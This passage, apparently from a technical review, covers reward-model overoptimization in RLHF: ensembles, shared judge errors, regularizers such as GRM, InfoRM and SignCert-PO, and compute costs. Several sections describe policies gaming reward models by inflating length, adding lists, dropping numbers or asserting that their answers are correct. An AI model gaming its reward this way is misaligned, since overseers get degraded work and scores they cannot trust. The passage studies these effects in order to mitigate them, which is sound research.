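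Real judges may not be independent, or may not even measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Shared error is therefore hardest to measure on open-ended prompts, where developers most need learned reward models.

### Members with the same or separate pretraining

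Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors by varying the stage at which reward models began to differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

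The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For TL;DR at the largest size, it averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on the responses that best-of-n selected. When one model picked a summary out of 64, it scored that summary 2.88 on average, while models with the same pretraining scored it 2.63 and models with different pretraining scored it 2.35. Separately pretrained models thus exposed 0.53 points of overrating, about half of which was shared by models with the same pretraining. At the two smaller sizes, those models shared more than 70% of the overrating. Errors common to all 25 models don't show up in this comparison.

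A still larger T5 reward model then judged ensembles of five. These are the rates at which the selected response beat one from the starting policy, using the mean rule and reward models with 3 billion parameters:

| Task | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, but it added much less on helpfulness. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged and could share some of their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also favored pretrain ensembles on TL;DR. On helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble were statistically indistinguishable, though single models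 were clearly worse.

The kind of ensemble mattered more in reinforcement learning. These are the larger T5 model's scores for helpfulness policies trained with the smallest reward models, again using the mean:

| KL penalty coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

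With a strong penalty, the single model, the fine-tune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble gave nearly the same result. As the penalty weakened, the single model failed first, then the fine-tune ensemble. The pretrain ensemble made a looser penalty worthwhile, but its score also fell at the weakest setting. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, scores from the larger T5 model showed no such drop for either ensemble over this range. PaLM 2's ratings were less favorable, and the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved away from its starting point.

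### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how the generated text changed during reinforcement learning, using reward models with 770 million parameters. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both when the policy was trained against the pretrain ensemble and when it was trained against each of three individual members. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so there was no basis in the human labels for rewarding them.

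When the policy was trained against the ensemble, its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied word for word. Preferred summaries in the labeled data were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, but the policy went far beyond anything in the data on both counts. When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries instead became shorter and dropped their numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting an article. Every member rewarded this, and ensembles of either kind barely improved on single models on that task.

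Pretrain ensembles, the more diverse kind, did not prevent any of these exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. Preference pairs constrain the members' scores on responses similar to those that people compared. On very different responses, the data does not correct the members, and they can all continue the same trend. For example, five models that each learn a slight preference for longer summaries will all give high scores to a summary twice the usual length.

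Members can share an error even as they disagree more about other comparisons. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, reward models agreed less and less about how to rank several summaries from the current policy, especially if they had different pretraining. They could still agree that longer summaries were better than the shorter ones the policy had started with.

### Why simulated labels favored ensembles

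These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling by using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance among its members. One reason is that their gold model was also used to score the results, so any bias the reward models learned from it counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and examined the text directly, so they could detect an exploit even if every reward model, including the judge, gave it a high score.

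The artificial label noise also suited ensembles, because combining scores works well against errors that differ between members. Random flips don't consistently favor any kind of response, so how a network fits them probably depends a good deal on its seed. This would explain why Coste and colleagues saw much more variance between members when labels were flipped. The members must still have shared some errors, since they had the same pretraining and the same flipped labels, and that could be why PPO without a KL penalty still led to some overoptimization.

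Eisenstein and colleagues also trained their policies for longer on the two preference tasks, with 20,000 steps at each setting of the KL penalty compared with 3,000 in most of the earlier PPO runs. A developer with human preference data should expect results closer to those of Eisenstein and colleagues, because human biases are systematic and every ensemble member can learn them.

### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

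Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number for an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma with 2 billion parameters and one on Mistral with 7 billion. The four were equivalent to 1.56 independent members on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another. These figures imply an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.56, so the effective number would stay below 2 however many similarly correlated models were added. Pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only 1.09 to 1.16 independent members. The error estimates relied on a single Llama-based judge, whose mistakes would have appeared as errors shared by the reward models, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

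In the same audit, the ensemble of four reduced overrating more than it improved the selected responses. With 32 candidates, overrating of the selected response fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap between the selected response and the best available candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Averaging may not account for all of these gains, because the comparison was with one particular DeBERTa model and the added members were different models.

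Afrin and Shihab made a fairer comparison in the grade-school math test where no aggregation rule clearly beat the plain mean. They compared the five-model ensemble with the average result of its members used singly. The ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, but the ensemble still failed to choose one in most of those cases. The gain is real but small, and it comes from one task and a weak 360-million-parameter model. A stronger model would give the ensemble more correct answers to choose from, and the gain could be quite different.

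Much larger models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

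Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same one, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting them by accuracy or by estimated error rates recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. A method that also accounted for the correlations recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

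These judges voted on categories, whereas a reward model ensemble averages scores, so the exact numbers don't apply to it. Kohli's closest test to reward modeling used 1,000 items from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. On these items, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Identifying the best judge in advance requires correct labels, but a developer who has some can test whether one strong model beats the whole group.

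### Training a policy against several judges

A shared error can also make judges reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. With a single strict judge, the larger model learned to say "I don't know" for 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before training, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. It had not forgotten them, since it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

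The cause was eleven wrong verdicts in a training set of 750 questions. The model had correctly answered twelve questions about former capitals, and the judge had rejected all but one of those answers. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the trained models still refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but had the same weakness. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. Taking the minimum score across judges would make this kind of error worse, because cautious rules only protect against overrating.

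Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same limitation with overrated answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. The reward was how confidently an evaluator answered "yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose above 90%, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy filled its solutions with formulaic claims that the answer had to be right. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but the policy still found wording that most of them accepted, and accuracy collapsed again. One of the four was the policy itself, which changed during training, so this was not a test of four fixed reward models.

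A small amount of outside information worked much better than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and showed it the true answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the collapse. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so the closest equivalent is to collect new human judgments of the policy's current responses.

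## Regularizing a single reward model

The alternative to an ensemble is a single reward model trained with a regularizer. The methods in this section all target the hidden state, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text it has processed. The scoring head computes the score from the hidden state after the last token, so anything that damages the hidden state also damages the score.

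### What ordinary training does to the hidden state

The scoring head starts with random weights. If the head is linear, the score is w · h, where w is the head's weights and h is the hidden state. Each step of Bradley-Terry training pushes the preferred response's hidden state in the direction of w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction, in proportion to σ(−gap), where the gap is the preferred score minus the rejected score. At the start, the gap is close to zero, so σ(−gap) is about 0.5. Because w is still random, training changes features the base model learned in pretraining before the head has learned anything about preferences. Researchers call this feature distortion and first studied it in image models.

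Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested whether distortion also affects reward models. They trained one reward model normally on 8,000 preference pairs and another with the pretrained network frozen, so that only the head could learn. The normally trained model was more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source, at 66.1% against 62.2%. The frozen model was more accurate on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, at 68.8% against 65.1%. The two were level on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers. With 40,000 pairs, the normally trained model was ahead on all three tests. Distortion thus seems to be mainly a problem with small datasets, and the direct evidence for it comes from one test.

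The loss causes a second problem. For a pair with gap g it equals log(1 + e^−g), which is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6 but never zero, so training keeps widening the gap even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced where this growth takes place. A linear head's score is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the length of w, which starts near 1, is still near 1 after training. The gradient for w is σ(−g) times the difference between the two hidden states. It stays small because the hidden states of two responses are almost alike early in training, and the gap is large later.

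The wider gaps must then come mostly from the hidden states. In 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, the average distance between the two hidden states of a pair grew throughout training, far more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth in the length of hidden states is the main source of overoptimization. An unfamiliar response may produce an unusually long hidden state for reasons unrelated to its quality, which makes its score extreme.

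### Keeping the language head

A language model normally has a language head, which turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) of Yang and colleagues keeps this head and attaches the scoring head beside it. For each preference pair, the network reads the prompt with both responses. The scoring head gives each response a score, and the two scores determine the Bradley-Terry loss. The language head computes the probability of the response text, which determines a text-generation loss. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

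loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

Training updates the same network through both heads, so a change that widens the score gap but ruins text prediction lowers one part of the loss and raises the other. By default, α is 0.01 and the scoring head has two layers with 1,024 units between them. A variant with a single linear layer works better with an α of 0.001. After training, scoring a response requires only the scoring head.

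GRM's gains were larger on unfamiliar tests than on familiar ones. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment. An 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an earlier reward model with the same base model and training data. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, then had GPT-4o compare their responses to 100 prompts. With Gemma reward models, GPT-4o chose the policy trained on GRM 68 times and the one trained on an ordinary reward model 27 times. With 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward models, the count was 73 to 21.

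### From an adversarial policy to a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues derived the text-generation loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy that exploits it. The reward model minimizes

Bradley-Terry loss + γ · max over π of [average score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where π_ref is the frozen base model and γ sets the weight of the contest. A reward model that lets some policy collect high scores without moving far from π_ref pays a penalty. As for any policy with a KL penalty, the adversary's best choice, π*, is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving this for the score gives

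r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the adversary's best result on a prompt is β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) exactly would mean scoring every possible response. To avoid this, suppose there is a set of calibration responses whose average score is zero. Averaging the equation over them makes the left side vanish, so on average

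β log Z(x) = −β · average of log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Since π_ref is fixed, reducing the adversary's gain now means raising the probability that π* gives to the calibration responses. Minimizing the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to imitate given texts, does this. The Bradley-Terry loss leads to a second text-generation loss, that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Replacing both scores of a pair with the right side of the score equation cancels log Z(x) and gives the DPO loss.

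The algebra is exact up to this point, but GRM departs from it in several ways. It uses the preferred responses for calibration, although nothing in training holds their average score at zero. Yang and colleagues also choose the weights of the SFT and DPO terms freely, whereas the derivation ties them to the other coefficients. The largest departure is that GRM replaces π*, which the scores completely determine in the derivation, with a language head whose probabilities need not agree with the scores. The text-generation loss can then influence the scores only through the shared hidden states, and it no longer limits what an adversary can gain. The derivation gives a reason to try these losses but does not prove that they protect against exploitation.

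A control experiment in the paper supports the simpler explanation that the text-generation loss protects pretrained features. Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in that loss with ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages, scientific papers and books. The derivation doesn't explain why this would help. With 400,000 preference pairs, this version worked about as well as GRM, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, compared with GRM's 79.8% and 73.4%. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, below GRM's 78.7% but above an ordinary reward model's 70.3%.

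### Which text-generation loss, and how much of it

Yang and colleagues tested three versions. The DPO version raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the base model that takes up extra memory. The next version drops the frozen copy. The SFT version ignores the rejected response and only raises the probability of the preferred one. These are the accuracies of the Gemma reward models on the two unfamiliar tests:

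| Text-generation loss | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| DPO | 79.2% | 73.4% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| DPO without frozen copy | 79.7% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT | 79.8% | 73.4% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With plenty of data, the choice of regularizer makes little difference. With less data, SFT works best and takes the least computation. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the SFT term comes from the adversary, while the DPO term only repeats the Bradley-Terry loss. It is also plausible, given the pretraining-text experiment, that the DPO losses train the network on the same labels a second time, whereas training it to imitate text helps preserve other abilities. Regularization can also lower accuracy. On RewardBench, a Gemma model with a linear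 head, trained on 40,000 pairs using the DPO loss without a frozen copy, scored 61.7%, below the 64.5% of the ordinary reward model.

The weight α on the text-generation (SFT) loss is the most influential setting. In tests with the 2-billion-parameter model, values of 0 and 0.1 both gave lower accuracy on unfamiliar data than values in between. A weight of 0.1 is probably too high because the SFT loss is much larger than the Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the model on preferences. GRM's SFT loss is −log σ(β log π(y|x)), with β = 0.1. For a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, log π(y|x) is −100 and the loss is about 10. The Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.69. With α = 0.01, the SFT loss contributes 0.1 to the total and the Bradley-Terry loss 0.69. With α = 0.1, they contribute 1.0 and 0.62, so the SFT loss is the larger of the two.

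The same arithmetic shows that the appropriate α depends on how the loss is written. For such improbable texts, GRM's SFT loss is almost equal to the ordinary SFT loss multiplied by 0.1, so the ordinary loss should need an α ten times smaller. When Yang and colleagues tried the ordinary loss with 400,000 pairs, an α of 0.001 did match GRM's default, scoring 80.2% on HHH-Alignment, while 0.005 scored 77.6%.

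GRM targets errors that arise when preference training overwrites what the base model had learned. It does little about labels that consistently favor the wrong trait, such as length. A network can predict text well and still encode how long a response is, so if the labels favor longer answers, the scoring head can learn to give them higher scores.

### Keeping the scores centered on zero

Hong and colleagues address the growth of hidden states with batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. It adds the squared average of all the scores in a training batch, for preferred and rejected responses alike:

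loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

This penalty pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, which depends only on the batch average. The paper describes it as a penalty on extreme scores and gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score, but that gradient does not follow from the formula. Scores of 12, 10, −10 and −12 average zero, so they incur no penalty. The penalty also cannot directly stop the gap between a pair's two scores from growing, because the gap cancels when the scores are added.

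Sum-to-zero regularization is a close relative of the per-pair penalty that gives ensemble members a common zero for each prompt. If a batch contains a single pair, the two penalties are identical apart from a constant factor. For B randomly chosen pairs, each with a midpoint halfway between its two scores, the expected batch penalty is

λ · [(mean midpoint)² + (variance of the midpoints)/B]

When the batch is large, the penalty on its average therefore fixes the overall average but only weakly constrains individual prompts. This would make it a poor substitute for the per-pair penalty in an ensemble, where each prompt needs its own zero point.

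Even so, the penalty changed the hidden states as Hong and colleagues intended. The hidden states' lengths varied much less than under ordinary training and stayed in the same range on unfamiliar data. They also measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a set of hidden states occupies. For an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on new data, a sign that the model represented the training examples with fewer directions. With the penalty, the two values were almost equal, at 33.5 and 33.6. It is not clear from the formula why centering the scores has this effect.

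To see which kind of novelty causes trouble, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 examples labeled by a gold model, with responses from 17 language models. They then tested them in four settings:

| Setting | Prompts | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Seen in training | The 17 training models |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | The 17 training models |
| Response-disjoint | Seen in training | Four other models |
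| Mutual-disjoint | New | Four other models |

New response styles caused most of the drop in an ordinary reward model's agreement with the gold model. On new prompts, Kendall's τ between the two models' rankings was 0.705 for responses from the models that produced its training responses and 0.587 for responses from other models (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy's response style changes as it trains. Reward models trained with sum-to-zero regularization agreed best with the gold model in all four settings, and within each model family their advantage grew with model size.

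The same experiment tested this diagnosis with other losses. One pushed preferred scores up and rejected scores down separately, which should make hidden states grow even more. It was consistently less accurate than the ordinary loss. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding a gap once it reaches a fixed size, sometimes did better than the ordinary loss on responses from new models. Dividing the scores by their magnitude did worse in every setting. These results fit the idea that unchecked growth is harmful, but growing gaps are probably not the only problem, because the hinge loss limits them most directly and helped only occasionally.

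Hong and colleagues also report a gain of more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs designed to test sensitivity to substance and style. The gain applies only to its hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style. In easy pairs, style favors the better response. These are the accuracies of 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Weight λ of the penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
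|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy did not change. The regularized model gained on hard pairs and lost almost as much on easy ones, as one would expect if it simply relied less on style. That can still be a good trade, because Hong and colleagues report that the RM-Bench study found accuracy on hard pairs to be the best predictor of how well a trained policy performed, while accuracy on easy pairs had almost no predictive value. The ordinary model was an existing public one, so its training may have differed in other ways. This is less of a concern because a penalty of only 0.0001 gave nearly the same accuracies.

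The trained policies also wrote more plainly. Hong and colleagues used the regularized reward model with λ = 0.001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. Average response length was 1,337, compared with 2,180 under the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges answers and a correction removes the advantage of length, the win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. The reported 7% improvement is relative, and the difference is 0.6 percentage points. In a separate run with a gold model, the gold score kept rising under the regularized reward model but stalled halfway through training under the ordinary one.

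Sum-to-zero regularization appears to reduce errors that come from style and unfamiliar wording, but not errors of substance. With λ = 0.01, accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs fell from 62.1% to 60.1%, and accuracy on code stayed at about 53%.

### Limiting the information behind the score

A response contains far more detail than a reward model needs to predict which of two responses people prefer. The model can use accidental details to fit its training labels, which then distorts its scores for new responses. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits how much detail from the response reaches the score by placing an information bottleneck between the language model and the scoring network.

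Let X be the text, Y the preference label and S a compressed representation of the text. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. InfoRM maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards information in S that predicts the label. The second penalizes whatever else S reveals about the text once the label is known. (This β sets the price of information and has nothing to do with the policy's KL penalty.)

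Neither term can be computed directly for long texts, so InfoRM uses bounds. For each response, the language model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d for every number in S. Training draws the numbers at random from these normal distributions, and a small network turns them into a score. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + β · (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

where each KL term measures how far a response's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number in S contributes

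½ · (m² + d² − 1 − log d²)

This penalty is zero when m = 0 and d = 1. The number is then random noise that carries no information about the response. With m = 2 and d = 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 nats, so training will produce these values only if they improve the predicted preferences enough to outweigh it.

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. With an ordinary reward model the gold score eventually fell, while with InfoRM it kept rising. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. These are the shares of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost, with the rest being ties:

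| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5% won, 12.0% lost | 70.4% won, 11.6% lost |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0% won, 19.5% lost | 68.6% won, 9.8% lost |
| Ensemble | 43.1% won, 23.8% lost | 61.4% won, 10.5% lost |

Combining the two approaches worked better still. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on helpfulness and by 63.3% to 6.6% on summaries. The bottleneck and the ensemble therefore seem to remove partly different errors. However, GPT-4 was the only judge, and Miao and colleagues note that its win rates depend on how the prompt is worded.

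InfoRM is designed to discard details that do not help predict the labels. Miao and colleagues give a reward model's preference for long answers as an example of what the bottleneck filters out, but the loss does not guarantee this. If annotators choose longer answers more often, length predicts the label, and it takes little information to encode because it is a single number. The bottleneck can remove this bias only if other information in the text predicts the labels well enough to make length redundant.

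### Estimating uncertainty from one model

Unlike an ensemble, a single regularized reward model has no other members whose disagreement could reveal an unreliable score. If it gives a strange response a high score, there is no variance across members to penalize. Several methods instead try to estimate how reliable each score is from the model's own features or weights.

One approach is to look for responses with unusual features. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify overoptimized responses, such as overly cautious or repetitive ones. On all 16 datasets, most of these responses lay far from those the policy had written before reinforcement learning, as measured in InfoRM's compressed representation. To compute a warning index from this pattern, the team groups the policy's current responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest original response,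 and adds up the distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. It remained low when InfoRM was the reward model.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures how far each individual response lies from the original ones, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses vary little. Overoptimized responses again lay much farther from the original ones than normal responses did. These signals don't require a gold model, so a developer can use them to decide when to stop training. However, they depend on the bottleneck, as Miao and colleagues found only a weak link between outliers and overoptimization in reward models without one.

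Another approach asks how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse its verdict. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to training methods such as GRPO, where the sign of a response's advantage decides whether the policy learns to produce it more or less often. With a linear scoring head, the advantage of response j is

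A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. Changing the weights w by a vector v changes the advantage by v · (h_j − h̄), which is at most the length of v times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one lies 2 units from the group's average hidden state and the other 10 units. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. Because the second response is so far from the average relative to its advantage, a slightly different scoring head could give it a below-average score.

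SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers for the two responses are 0.6 and −1. The policy still learns from the first response, but less strongly, and is pushed away from the second. In practice, the developer sets ε so that a chosen fraction of each batch gets a negative multiplier.

Although the formula considers changes only in the scoring head, it also predicted what happened when Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole network. The rank correlation between Δ and how often the sign survived was 0.72. Responses with a larger Δ also agreed more often with the gold model about the sign. The next table compares SignCert-PO with three alternatives: an ordinary variant of GRPO, an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty, and AdvPO, a method from 2024. AdvPO also estimates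 uncertainty from a single model's last-layer features, but needs the reward model's training data to do so. The figures are win rates against human-written or other reference responses:

| Task and policy | Ordinary GRPO variant | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
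| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, TL;DR with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did no better than ordinary training, while BSPO, which regularizes the reward model's training, had a win rate of 78.3%. Ono and colleagues used smaller models in the ensemble to keep the total number of parameters comparable. The ensemble's weakest result was on TL;DR with the Pythia 1B policy, and using larger models did not improve it. Some of the figures, including most of the ensemble's, come from a single run.

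These results partly answer the objection. A single model can provide a useful warning signal for individual responses, but this signal does not replace other safeguards. When Ono and colleagues lowered the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with SignCert-PO as well. The method can also miss a learned error, just as an ensemble can miss an error that its members share. If a reward model has firmly learned that longer summaries are better, a long, bad summary may differ from its group in the direction that the scoring head rewards. Its Δ is then large, and SignCert-PO treats the wrong score as reliable.

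## Computation and memory, and ways to make ensembles cheaper

An ensemble takes more compute to train and run than a single reward model, and more memory. Developers train the ensemble once but run it on every response the policy generates, so scoring can easily become the largest cost.

### Training several models

Yang and colleagues needed about 93.6 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 preference pairs, with two passes over the data on Nvidia A6000 GPUs. A 2-billion-parameter model took 30.4 GPU-hours. At those rates, an ensemble of five would take about 468 GPU-hours at the larger size and 152 at the smaller. The members train independently, so a developer with five times as many GPUs can train all five in the time one takes.

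These times are for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weights and trains a small add-on. Training every weight in a network with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token: 2N to compute the output (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), 2N to pass the error back through the network, and 2N to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of the last step because most weights stay fixed, so it takes about 4N. Training every weight would therefore need about 1.5 times as much arithmetic.

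Coste and colleagues defended ensembles by pointing out that fine-tuning a few copies takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger model. Token counts support this claim. Meta pretrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Two passes over 40,000 pairs cover 160,000 texts. Yang and colleagues cut each text off at 1,024 tokens, so the total is at most 164 million tokens. Pretraining therefore uses at least 12,000 times as much text as training one reward model and 2,400 times as much as training five.

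However, many developers don't face that choice, because they can download a larger model that someone else has pretrained. Instead of five reward models with 7 billion parameters each, they can use one with 35 billion, which takes about as much arithmetic to fine-tune and run. The defense also covers only training, not scoring.

### Holding them in memory

Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 GB and five take 70 GB. On an 80 GB data-center GPU, that leaves only 10 GB for the policy.

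Training a network takes much more memory than running it. With the common Adam optimizer, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB, plus working space. Developers can train ensemble members one after another, so peak training memory doesn't grow with the size of the ensemble, but all the members have to be available together during policy optimization.

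At this network size, PPO needs 112 GB each for the policy and the critic, and 14 GB each for the frozen starting policy and the reward model, for a total of 252 GB. Using five reward models instead of one raises the total to 308 GB, an increase of 22%. GRPO has no critic, so it needs only 140 GB with one reward model, and using five raises that to 196 GB, an increase of 40%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that they could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because PPO would have had to load all three into memory. However, their table of results for PPO-trained policies includes a row for separate models, which they don't explain. To save memory, a system can load one model at a time, score a whole batch with it and move on to the next, but this makes training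 slower.

### Scoring during policy optimization

To estimate the cost of scoring, suppose that all the networks have N parameters and that the policy learns from each response once. Per token of the response, the steps take roughly this many operations:

| Step | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model scores it | 2N | 2N |
| Frozen starting policy computes the KL penalty | 2N | 2N |
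| Critic estimates the expected score | 2N | – |
| Policy update | 6N | 6N |
| Critic update | 6N | – |
| Total | 20N | 12N |

Four more reward models add 8N operations, which is 40% of the total for PPO and 67% for GRPO. The percentage is higher for GRPO only because the rest of the procedure requires fewer operations.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Yang and colleagues had PPO go over each batch of responses four times, which raises the total computation to 56N and lowers the share added by four extra reward models to 14%. Smaller reward models also add less computation. Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Assuming one update per response and a critic as large as the policy, going from one reward model to five adds 1.4% with their 44-million-parameter reward models and 37% with their largest, which have 1.3 billion parameters.

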